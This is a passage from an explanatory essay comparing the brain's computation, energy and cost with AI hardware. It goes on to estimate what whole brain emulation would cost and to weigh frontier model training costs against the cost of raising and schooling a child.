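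Carlsmith's case seems stronger for a machine that only has to match the brain's performance on tasks, but no one can test it yet. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. No simulation yet behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main reason. All of these figures assume the right software, and the worm simulations suggest that it may be harder to get than enough chips.

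### Dollars per hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders convert FLOP/s into dollars using the H100, then a new Nvidia chip, which they estimate averages about 1e15 useful FLOP/s. The cheapest cloud price they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, and they assumed that very large buyers would pay $2.50. At $2.50, a dollar an hour buys 4e14 FLOP/s. For any other chip, the hourly cost is F × p/u, where F is the FLOP/s needed, p is the chip's hourly rent and u is the useful FLOP/s it delivers.

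The power figures below are for Nvidia's eight-H100 server, which draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | Cost per hour (2023) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Carlsmith's low end | 2.5 cents | 14 W |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | $2.50 | 1.4 kW |
| 1e17 | Carlsmith's high end for simple neuron models | $250 | 140 kW |
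| 1e20 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | $250,000 | 140 MW |
| 1e21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | $2.5 million | 1.4 GW |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use $25 an hour as the price at which a machine competes with human workers. In 2023, $25 an hour bought 1e16 FLOP/s. Enough computation to match a brain would therefore have cost a tenth of that price if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and 10,000 times that price if it takes 1e20.

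The price of computation has been falling. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that computation per dollar rose about 2.1 times between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and the H100, or some 27% a year, close to the long-run rate that Epoch AI measured for such chips between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, the price of a FLOP halves about every three years. Projecting from the 2023 price, if the pace held from May 2023 to October 2026, 1e15 FLOP/s would now cost about $1.10 an hour and 1e20 about $110,000. Actual rents also depend on demand for chips, and a shortage can keep them high while the hardware improves.

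At 27% a year, the trend would close a tenfold cost gap in premise 4 in a little under ten years and a 10,000-fold gap in nearly forty. But the trend may not last that long. The H100 server offered no more transistors per dollar than its predecessor, and the gain came from getting 2.2 times as much arithmetic out of each transistor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become at most about 100 times better before it reaches physical limits, so they think most of any further fall in cost would have to come from needing less computation.

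### Memory may cost more than arithmetic

The $2.50 pays only for arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes there is as much memory and communication as the arithmetic requires, and he says in practice FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to recompute the network's anatomy at every time step.

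By a rough calculation, holding a brain-sized model in memory could cost far more than doing its arithmetic. If the model stores one byte for each of 1e15 synapses, it needs 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 12,500 chips, which cost about $31,000 an hour to rent at $2.50 per chip per hour. The arithmetic for one brain would need only one chip. With 1e14 synapses, the rent would still be about $3,100 an hour.

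Slower storage would hold the weights for much less money, but the machine would then have to move them to its processors. In the synapse count, each spike at a synapse requires one addition, which uses that synapse's weight. A chip doing 1e15 additions a second would have to fetch 1e15 weights a second, far more than its memory can supply. If the weights are spread over thousands of chips, the spikes also have to travel between them. Brains mostly avoid this because they store each synapse's strength in the synapse, where they use it.

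If 12,500 copies of the same model run at once on those 12,500 chips, they can share one set of weights, and the cost per copy falls back to about $2.50 plus the cost of each copy's short-term memory. This works only while the copies stay identical. If every copy learned as a brain does, by changing its own synapses, each would need its own 1,000 terabytes. So a fleet of identical workers could be cheap to run even when a single artificial person who remembers last week and learned from it is expensive.

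### Power and the limits of efficiency

A cluster of H100 servers that drew 2 megawatts, as much as the one Jamadar and colleagues compared with the brain, would deliver about 1.4e18 FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, the cluster could match 1,400 brains, using about 80 times a real brain's power for each. If it takes 1e20 FLOP/s, the cluster would provide little more than 1% of one brain's computation and be some eight million times less efficient than a brain. The gap in efficiency could therefore be anywhere from two orders of magnitude to nearly seven, and narrowing that range requires a better estimate of the brain's computation, not a more careful measurement of the cluster's power.

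The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times the brain's power, and that closing the gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years. He didn't say how much computation he thought a brain did, but Sandberg estimated it from the power figure. At 25 nanojoules per operation, Sandberg's average for the world's computers at the time, 10 terawatts would power 4e20 operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg also pointed out that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three as Krauss's timeline implied. The H100 server needs about 1.4e-12 joules per useful FLOP, so even 4e20 FLOP/s would now take about 0.6 gigawatts. That is less than a ten-thousandth of Krauss's figure, largely because he seems to have started from ordinary computers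 instead of the best ones for the job.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, claims that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency and that this rules out a sudden takeoff. If he is right, an AI could not design hardware that did a million times as much thinking on the same power, as it might if brains were wasteful. More thinking would require more chips and power stations, which take years to build.

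The brain doesn't look close to the thermodynamic limits on energy use. Sandberg used a simple model in which the brain loses about one bit of information per spike. If each of 100 billion neurons spikes once a second, the minimum power is around 1e-10 watts, about 11 orders of magnitude less than the brain uses. This probably overstates the gap in favor of Cannell's critics, since it ignores most of what happens at synapses. But even a signal crossing a synapse takes about 1e-14 joules, three million times the minimum for erasing a bit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use between 1e5 and 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

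Sandberg's paper also contains a calculation that helps Cannell's case. If every synapse did as much computation as a full Hodgkin-Huxley model, about 1.2 million FLOP/s, the whole brain would do about 1e21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP also erased a single bit, the brain would be within a factor of 17 of the thermodynamic limit. So the dispute about efficiency is largely the old dispute about brain-equivalent compute, because the brain must be far from the limit if it does 1e15 FLOP/s but could be close to it at 1e21.

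Cannell's claim, however, is about practical limits, which are stricter. Real hardware has to send signals quickly, reliably and over a distance, and it uses energy just to stay ready to send them. According to figures from Lennie that Sandberg cites, neurons use about 28% of the brain's energy to maintain their resting voltage and about 13% to produce spikes. A large gap between the brain's energy use and the thermodynamic minimum leaves room for more efficient machines, but it doesn't show that anybody can build them.

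A brain could also be close to the best possible machine for running neurons and still be an inefficient way to do a particular job. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 250-watt chip would use 0.025 joules even if it took 100 microseconds. Sorting is the kind of work that suits computers best, and no one knows how much of a scientist's thinking has a similar shortcut. But Sandberg is right that the brain's energy use shows only that some system can think on 20 watts, and sets no minimum for systems that work differently.

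Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computation. The H100 server sold for about $349,000. Running it at full power for five years, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost about $50,000, or an eighth of the combined total. A machine that did a capable engineer's work using 70 times as much power as a brain would need 14 cents of electricity an hour, far less than the engineer's wage. AI can therefore be worth running long before it is as efficient as a brain, and matching the brain's efficiency would save only part of the small share spent on electricity.

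Power is a more serious limit on the number of copies. Davidson's mark for AI clearly exceeding humanity is ten billion copies, which would need about 14 terawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, comparable to all the power humanity uses. If Cannell is right about the limits of hardware, better chips could reduce that only so far, and a population this large would have to wait for new power stations, though a smaller one would not. At full capacity, the New Carlisle site could power about 700,000 copies on 2023 chips if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, but only seven if each needs 1e20.

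## What it would cost to copy a human brain

The costs above cover chips, but not the program that would run on them. Whole brain emulation would get the program by copying a brain that already works. Researchers would have to record the living brain's activity, map its wiring after death, fit a model to both sets of data, and run the model with some kind of body. Only the wiring map has a well-studied price. At a recent rate of about $100 a neuron, it would cost $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human, so premise 2 of the cost argument has its strongest support here.

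### Recording a living brain

Recordings show how neurons behave, which a wiring map doesn't, and researchers can later test the model against them. The usual method in animals is calcium imaging. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing cell, then film the brain through a microscope that typically costs more than $500,000.

The glow fades too slowly to show every spike, and filming more neurons usually means filming each one less often. Researchers have recorded about 80% of a larval zebrafish's neurons roughly once a second, and about a million of a mouse's neurons, a little over 1%, twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that nobody had yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike visible. More money would not fix this in mammals, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes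 can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down.

Researchers can't use calcium imaging in humans because of ethical objections to adding the genes it requires. Surgeons have put fine electrical probes into patients' brains during operations, and one probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but even a sharp scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain individually will never be feasible.

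### Imaging the tissue

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every slice with an electron microscope. The images must be sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres wide.

A mouse's brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, that makes 5e17 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. The fastest microscopes average up to 2e8 voxels a second once downtime is included, so one of them would need

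5e17 ÷ 2e8 = 2.5e9 seconds ≈ 80 years.

Imaging a mouse's brain would take one microscope 80 years, so 20 microscopes could finish in four. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that the work would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. The cost estimate may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of using such a microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, 80 years of imaging would cost between $700 million and $3.5 billion, though a facility built for the purpose might pay less.

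*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, puts the human brain at 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. The post describes the four-year mouse scan as already done, but the figure is a projection. Scaling it up in proportion gives 192,000 years of microscope time and a cost of $480 billion to $720 billion at Wellcome's prices. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Storage is the easier problem, since one compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. A handful of large data centres could hold the remaining 20 or so exabytes.

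### Tracing the wiring

Software then has to work out which shapes in successive images belong to the same neuron. An axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single mistake may split it in two or join it to a neighbour. People check and correct the result, a step called proofreading.

For the 1986 map of the worm *C. elegans*, researchers spent 15 years tracing about 300 neurons with coloured pens on printed images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 a neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million. An early effort on the fruit fly needed 11 hours of work per neuron. A later project, FlyWire, used better software to cut this to about 19 minutes and mapped a brain of some 140,000 neurons. The $100 figure comes from recent work on larval zebrafish, and is partly a forecast because the proofreading was still under way in 2025.

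Multiplying by the number of neurons gives

70 million × $100 = $7 billion for a mouse

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion for a human.

Both sums could be too low, because mammalian neurons are bigger and have more complicated branches. A larval zebrafish's brain fits 100,000 neurons into 0.08 cubic millimetres. A mouse's brain has about nine times as much tissue to image per neuron as the zebrafish's, and a human's has about 17 times as much. Proofreading just the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron in a mouse's cortex takes around 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $400 per neuron, or $28 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. But the average should be lower, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, and the neocortex, where they are common, holds only about 8.6 million of the mouse's neurons.

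The published budgets are similar. Schons reports that Wellcome estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading a mouse's brain, or $100 to $300 a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that it could cost "upwards of $1 billion". E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops a rival method, adapted Wellcome's estimate and added $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them automatically. It says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but its figures put the share between 86% and 95%. It also says proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 billion to $30 billion, which is well above the total it gives.

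### How far the price could fall

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of findings by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows the cost falling to around $1 a neuron by 2030. Its budget thresholds are $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, or $14 and $1.16 a neuron. Between 1986 and 2025 the cost fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. It would have to halve every nine months to fall from $100 to $1 by 2030. The historical trend is rough because each point represents a different animal, but the target clearly depends on new methods.

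Automated proofreading could save the most. A 2025 preprint describes PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways to assemble the traced fragments and then judges which look like plausible neurons. Its developers report that people using it can proofread 84 times as much. If that held for the neurons in the mouse's cortex that cost $400 each, the cost would fall to about $5 each. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that others still need to confirm the result on different kinds of data.

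E11 Bio labels neurons with protein barcodes. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them, so software can match two fragments of the same neuron even when the piece between them is missing. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The genes have to get into nearly every neuron, but one of the better viruses, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. A human donor would also need the treatment while alive, because dead neurons can't make the proteins.

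In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, often to 4 to 16 times its original length, until an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. They can also label particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss. A team using a version called LICONN traced mouse neurons about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy, but imaged only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. However, light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, so a laboratory could buy more of them, and faster ones exist that might work with the same tissue.

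Once proofreading is cheap, the cost of imaging limits how far the total can fall. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone costs $3 to $4 per mouse neuron and $6 to $8 per human neuron. Free proofreading would therefore be enough to meet the $1 billion threshold for a mouse brain, but meeting the $100 billion threshold for a human brain would also require imaging to become at least five times cheaper.

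### From a map to a working model

A complete map of a brain's connections would still not be enough to emulate it, because the map would show little about how strongly neurons affect one another, how each responds to its inputs or which chemicals modulate them. Zanichelli and colleagues mostly blame missing data of this kind for the limited success of the worm simulations.

Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Researchers can't work out a brain's settings just by watching it either, because different settings can produce the same activity, as in the crustacean circuit. They need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes, which they can do in worms, flies and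 fish but not neuron by neuron in a living person.

Even the worm requires a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, based on how quickly the errors fell as data increased, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

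The plan for humans is to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals, check them in mice, and use them to fill in what a human map leaves out. This is sensible, but nobody knows whether the rules will carry over to humans, partly because many of the worm's neurons don't use spikes. A human map would cost $8.6 trillion today and would be a very valuable scientific resource, but there would be no way to use it to emulate a person.

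Small brains are a much more realistic goal. Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. At $100 a neuron, mapping a fly's wiring would cost only $14 million, so most of the money would presumably go to recordings, experiments and modelling.

### What researchers have simulated so far

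Simulations already exist at every scale from worm to human, but the larger ones reproduce much less of any real animal's brain. The mouse row in the table describes a project by the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners, which Dueweke announced for the institute. The other rows come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
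| Worm | 136 of about 300 | Consumer computers can run worm models | Over half the neurons, neuropeptides, most behaviours |
| Fly brain | About 127,400 | One graphics chip can run a network this size | Body, background activity, direct electrical connections, most chemical modulation |
| Mouse cortex | Whole cortex (about 8.6 million in a real mouse) | Fugaku supercomputer | A real mouse's wiring, activity beyond the resting state |
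| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time | A real person's wiring, the rest of the brain |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time | A real person's wiring |

The worm model, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body with 96 muscles and wriggles towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its developers checked only five of their single-neuron models against direct electrical recordings and had to infer the settings for the rest.

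The fly model is the best evidence that copying a brain's wiring can reproduce some of what the brain does. Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map, gave every neuron the same simple equations, and adjusted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, until the model responded correctly to sugar. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But the circuits for those behaviors are some of the fly's best understood, and the tests didn't cover learning. Other groups have built virtual flies that walk and fly, but a trained artificial network controls the flight, rather than a copy of a fly's brain.

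The mouse simulation models the branches of each neuron and the flow of ions through them. But the largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone had densely mapped by 2025 was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, so most of the simulated wiring can't be a copy of a real mouse's.

The human-scale models mainly test whether computers can handle that many neurons. Lu and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each region has and how likely two regions are to connect. Their model has as many neurons as a human brain but only 47.8 trillion synapses, while estimates for a real brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They tuned the model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI scans, but fMRI averages over thousands of neurons, so the resemblance can't show whether the individual connections are right, and the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

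### The first copy and the later ones

The first emulation of a person would be enormously expensive, but each further copy would cost little more than the computer that ran it, because the same file could be reused without more microscopes or proofreaders. In the cost formula from the first section, the $8.6 trillion map is part of D, the development cost, which all the copies share. If there were only one copy and it worked 10,000 hours, it would have to earn $860 million an hour to cover the map. With a million copies each working that long, the figure would be $860 an hour, or $8.60 if mapping cost $1 a neuron.

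Running the copies could then cost more than making the map. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons takes 1e18 FLOP/s, which would cost about $2,500 an hour at 2023 prices. A more detailed model would cost more.

All million copies would begin as the same person, with the same skills and memories, so an employer who wanted a million different engineers would have to scan a million people. Emulating each new person would cost less than the first attempt, because the methods and the rules for fitting a model would already exist, but each brain would still need its own imaging, tracing and proofreading.

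## What it costs to train an AI and to raise a human

Developers of today's leading AI systems get their software by training an artificial network, not by scanning a brain. The network can do nothing useful at first, and training repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes a lot of computation, energy and money. So does raising a baby to become an engineer, and premise 1 of the cost argument leaves out most of what that requires. How the two compare depends on the unit. Training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about as much computation as 500 human brains perform while growing up, as much energy as 18,000 people get from food while growing up, and as much money as it takes to raise and school 1,000 American children.

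### Lifetimes of computation

The comparison in computation comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which in her report means AI that could raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. To guess how much computation it would take to train, she started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest is the *lifetime anchor*, the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. She took 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, close to Carlsmith's central estimate, and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

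1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, or 20 lifetimes. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

These ratios are only as reliable as the estimate of how much computation a brain does. If a brain does 1e17 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took as much computation as five human lifetimes. If it does 1e20, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, training Grok 4 took half of one percent of a lifetime's computation, and nobody has yet trained a model with anything close to the computation in a single childhood.

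Cotra expected a machine to learn less efficiently than a child. She assumed that if the lifetime anchor was the right starting point, training would probably take about 1,000 times as much computation as the anchor, or 1e27 FLOP, partly because artificial networks need far more examples than people do. She also drew on Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing than running.

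Even with the extra factor of 1,000, she gave the lifetime hypothesis only a 5% chance of being right. A lifetime's worth of computation was already cheap, and in 2019 AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used a tenth of that amount. She reasoned that if a few hundred million dollars could buy a machine that transformed the economy, some company would have bought it.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, replied that no one can pay to train an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks. He thought there was a more than about 25% chance that, once researchers understood this algorithm, training would cost less than $10 million.

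Byrnes also thought the factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of artificial hardware twice, because Carlsmith's estimate already translates what neurons do into what silicon chips would have to do. Byrnes guessed that the true factor was well below one, because a programmer who understands what a circuit is for doesn't have to simulate its neurons. His example is a ring of perhaps 30 neurons that a wave of activity circles repeatedly. A computer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or it could calculate a sine wave with one line of code.

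The last point is persuasive for circuits that researchers understand, but they understand few of the ones that matter for reasoning. Events since 2021 fit both views. Companies have trained ordinary networks with hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of computation without multiplying economic growth by ten, which is weak evidence against the idea that such networks learn with as little computation as people do. It is not evidence either way about an algorithm that remains unknown.

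### Whether evolution counts

Cotra notes that, unlike an untrained network, a newborn may already have some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects move, all as a result of natural selection. If a model has to learn these things from scratch, perhaps its training should be compared with a childhood plus the evolution that preceded it. The *evolution anchor* is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history.

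Cotra assumed that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 1e16 seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she took a nematode worm as the average, at 1e4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 1e21 such animals were alive at any moment:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

That is 200 trillion times the computation used for Grok 4. At 2023 prices, this much computation would cost about 7e22 dollars, or hundreds of millions of years of the world's economic output. If training had to repeat evolution, the cost argument would hold for this century and probably for all later ones.

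Cotra gave this hypothesis a 10% chance, and another 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of her anchors implied. She gave most of the remaining probability to hypotheses that extrapolate from how much training existing networks need as they get larger. Their central estimates run from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, and the lowest is 20,000 times as large as Grok 4's training run.

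She had good reasons to think that engineers could do better than evolution. The number of worms in the soil depends on the food supply, not on how many an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of an animal's brain, because a clever animal can still drown. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than all the world's nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history. On that scale, it should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish, but it could beat nearly all human players at StarCraft II.

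Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that 1e41 could be far too low for an upper bound. The figure covers only what went on in the animals' nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, including the weather, food and predators. He thought this could add many orders of magnitude. The objection is a good reason not to treat the anchor as an upper bound, but it matters much less for systems that learn from text, because the text already exists and nobody has to simulate the world that produced it.

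According to Scott Alexander's *Bio Anchors*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the right anchor for training compute lies between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience. This is sensible, but the compute estimates for the two differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

Whether to count evolution depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to discover a good learning algorithm has a reason to count it, since evolution is the only process known to have found one as good as ours. But evolution happened once for all humans and doesn't have to be repeated for each child. Each child inherits the result as a genome, which Cotra puts at about 750 megabytes. Language models also inherit something from evolution, because they learn from text written by people who evolved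 and were educated. A comparison between training one more engineer and training one more model should therefore count evolution for both or for neither.

### Food and electricity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the energy used to train an AI model with the energy used to raise a human at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. People talk about the energy needed to train a model, he said, "but it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which he put at about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reported the remark as a defence of AI's use of resources. Business leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark.

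Altman gave no figures, but the sum is easy. A person who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of 100 watts:

100 W × 20 years ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The brain's share, at 20 watts, is 3.5 MWh. Small children eat less than this, so the total is a little high.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310,000 MWh of electricity. Epoch started with 246 million hours of H100 chip use at up to 700 watts per chip. It roughly doubled the resulting energy to account for other server equipment, added a fifth for cooling and losses, and assumed that the machines drew three quarters of their maximum power on average. The estimate is uncertain because the chip-hours are based on vague public statements by xAI. If it is about right, training used as much energy as nearly 18,000 people get from food between birth and age 20, or as much as 89,000 brains use in that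 time. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Patterson and colleagues at Google estimated 1,287 MWh, as much as 74 people get from food over the same period.

Altman is therefore right that a human takes a lot of energy to train, but a frontier model takes thousands of times more. These estimates cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI says companies use many times as much computation on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release.

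The gap shrinks if we also count the energy used to produce a person's food. Tractors, fertiliser, refrigerators and cookers use several times more energy than the food contains, or about ten times more by a common estimate for the United States. At that ratio, the total would be 175 MWh per person, and Grok 4's electricity would equal the energy for about 1,800 people. A broader count would also include heating, transport and everything else a society does while its children grow up. Based on the national figures that Epoch AI uses, an American accounts for about 81 MWh of energy a year, or 1,600 MWh over 20 years. Grok 4's electricity then equals the energy for about 190 young Americans. Since a power station burns two or three units of gas to produce one unit of electricity, counting the fuel on both sides would raise this to between 400 and 600.

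The choice of what to include changes the answer by a factor of nearly 100. The broadest count seems the fairest if the question is what it takes to produce a skilled adult in a rich country, because becoming an engineer takes more than food. But most of that energy goes to living, and people would use it whether or not anyone needed engineers. This also weakens Altman's remark as a defence of AI's power use, because the electricity used to train a model comes on top of what people already consume.

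### The price of a child and the price of a model

The US Department of Agriculture last estimated the cost of raising a child for children born in 2015. It expected a middle-income married couple to spend $233,610 by the time the child turned 18, mostly on housing, food and childcare, or about $290,000 in 2022 prices. Public schools spent $15,633 per pupil in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Census Bureau, so 13 years of school cost about $203,000 at that rate. Raising and schooling a child therefore costs roughly $500,000.

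The total leaves out university and the parents' own time. Two hours of their time a day for 18 years, valued at $15 an hour, would add about $200,000. The computation in one lifetime anchor happens to cost about as much as raising a child. A billion seconds on one H100, at $2.50 an hour, comes to $694,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost about $490 million. It got the same answer whether it multiplied the chip-hours by rental prices or added the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. Raising and schooling 980 children costs the same amount. The $490 million excludes the work needed to find out which training run was worth doing.

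*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the share of research and development computing spending that went to final training runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, and the final runs for the models it released made up 9.6% of that. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and models it never released. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose figures became available when they went public. If xAI's spending followed OpenAI's pattern, the total computing cost of developing Grok 4 would be about $5.1 billion.

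Staff and other expenses add to the cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts for the first half of 2026 when it filed to sell shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies costs of about $17 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion of this on computing and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and payments to partners, which leaves roughly $5 billion for staff and everything else.

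Much of the computing goes to serving customers, which is a running cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts this cost at $2.38 billion, compared with at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and the $3.2 billion for sales and partners from the $17 billion leaves $11.4 billion, which is a generous estimate of what Anthropic spent on development in six months and would have been enough to raise 23,000 children.

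### How many copies break even

Parents and taxpayers pay the $500,000 again for every new person, while all the copies of a model share one development cost, D. If H is the cost of bringing up one person, the cost per worker is the same when the number of copies is

n = D ÷ H.

The number of copies required, n, is 980 for Grok 4's final run alone and 23,000 for Anthropic's $11.4 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. Even if all of that were charged to a single model, including the cost of serving customers, n would be only 68,000.

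An obvious objection is that models don't last. A person who costs $500,000 to bring up may work for 40 years, while a company often replaces its best model within months. The comparison should therefore be per hour of work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years puts in 80,000 hours, so the upbringing costs $6.25 for each of them. A copy that runs day and night for six months works about 4,380 hours. To match $6.25 an hour, the number of copies must be

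n = D ÷ (4,380 × $6.25).

| What counts as the cost of the model | Cost | Copies needed, ignoring lifespan | Copies needed if the model lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, final run only | $490 million | 980 | 18,000 |
| Grok 4, with experiments at OpenAI's 2024 ratio | $5.1 billion | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Anthropic's development spending, first half of 2026 | $11.4 billion | 23,000 | 420,000 |
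| All of OpenAI's costs in 2025 | $34 billion | 68,000 | 1.2 million |

The objection is a good one, since it multiplies the number of copies by 18. But the larger numbers are not out of reach. At $2.50 an hour, the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers would have rented about 217,000 H100s for the whole six months. If a copy needs 1e15 FLOP/s, that is 217,000 copies, already half of the 420,000 in the table. (Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, so this is only a rough conversion.)

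If a copy needs 1e20 FLOP/s, however, it would cost $250,000 an hour to run at 2023 prices, and no saving on training could make up for that. Copying is an advantage only if the copies are cheap to run. High training costs are therefore weak evidence that cost limits AI progress unless running costs are high too.

The table is also based on the assumption that a copy does as much useful work in an hour as a person does. Today's models do some tasks much faster than people and fail at others, so nobody yet knows how many copies replace a worker. It is easier to check whether customers pay enough to cover development. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year nearly covered all its costs, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, while paying to develop the next models.

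When a company replaces a model, it keeps its chips, its data and what it learned from failed experiments. Some of that knowledge also reaches competitors. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip experiments that others have paid for by reading publications, studying the leading models' behaviour or training on their outputs. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Developers choose to retire models, usually because a newer one is worth more, so they could keep using the old ones if new models stopped being better.

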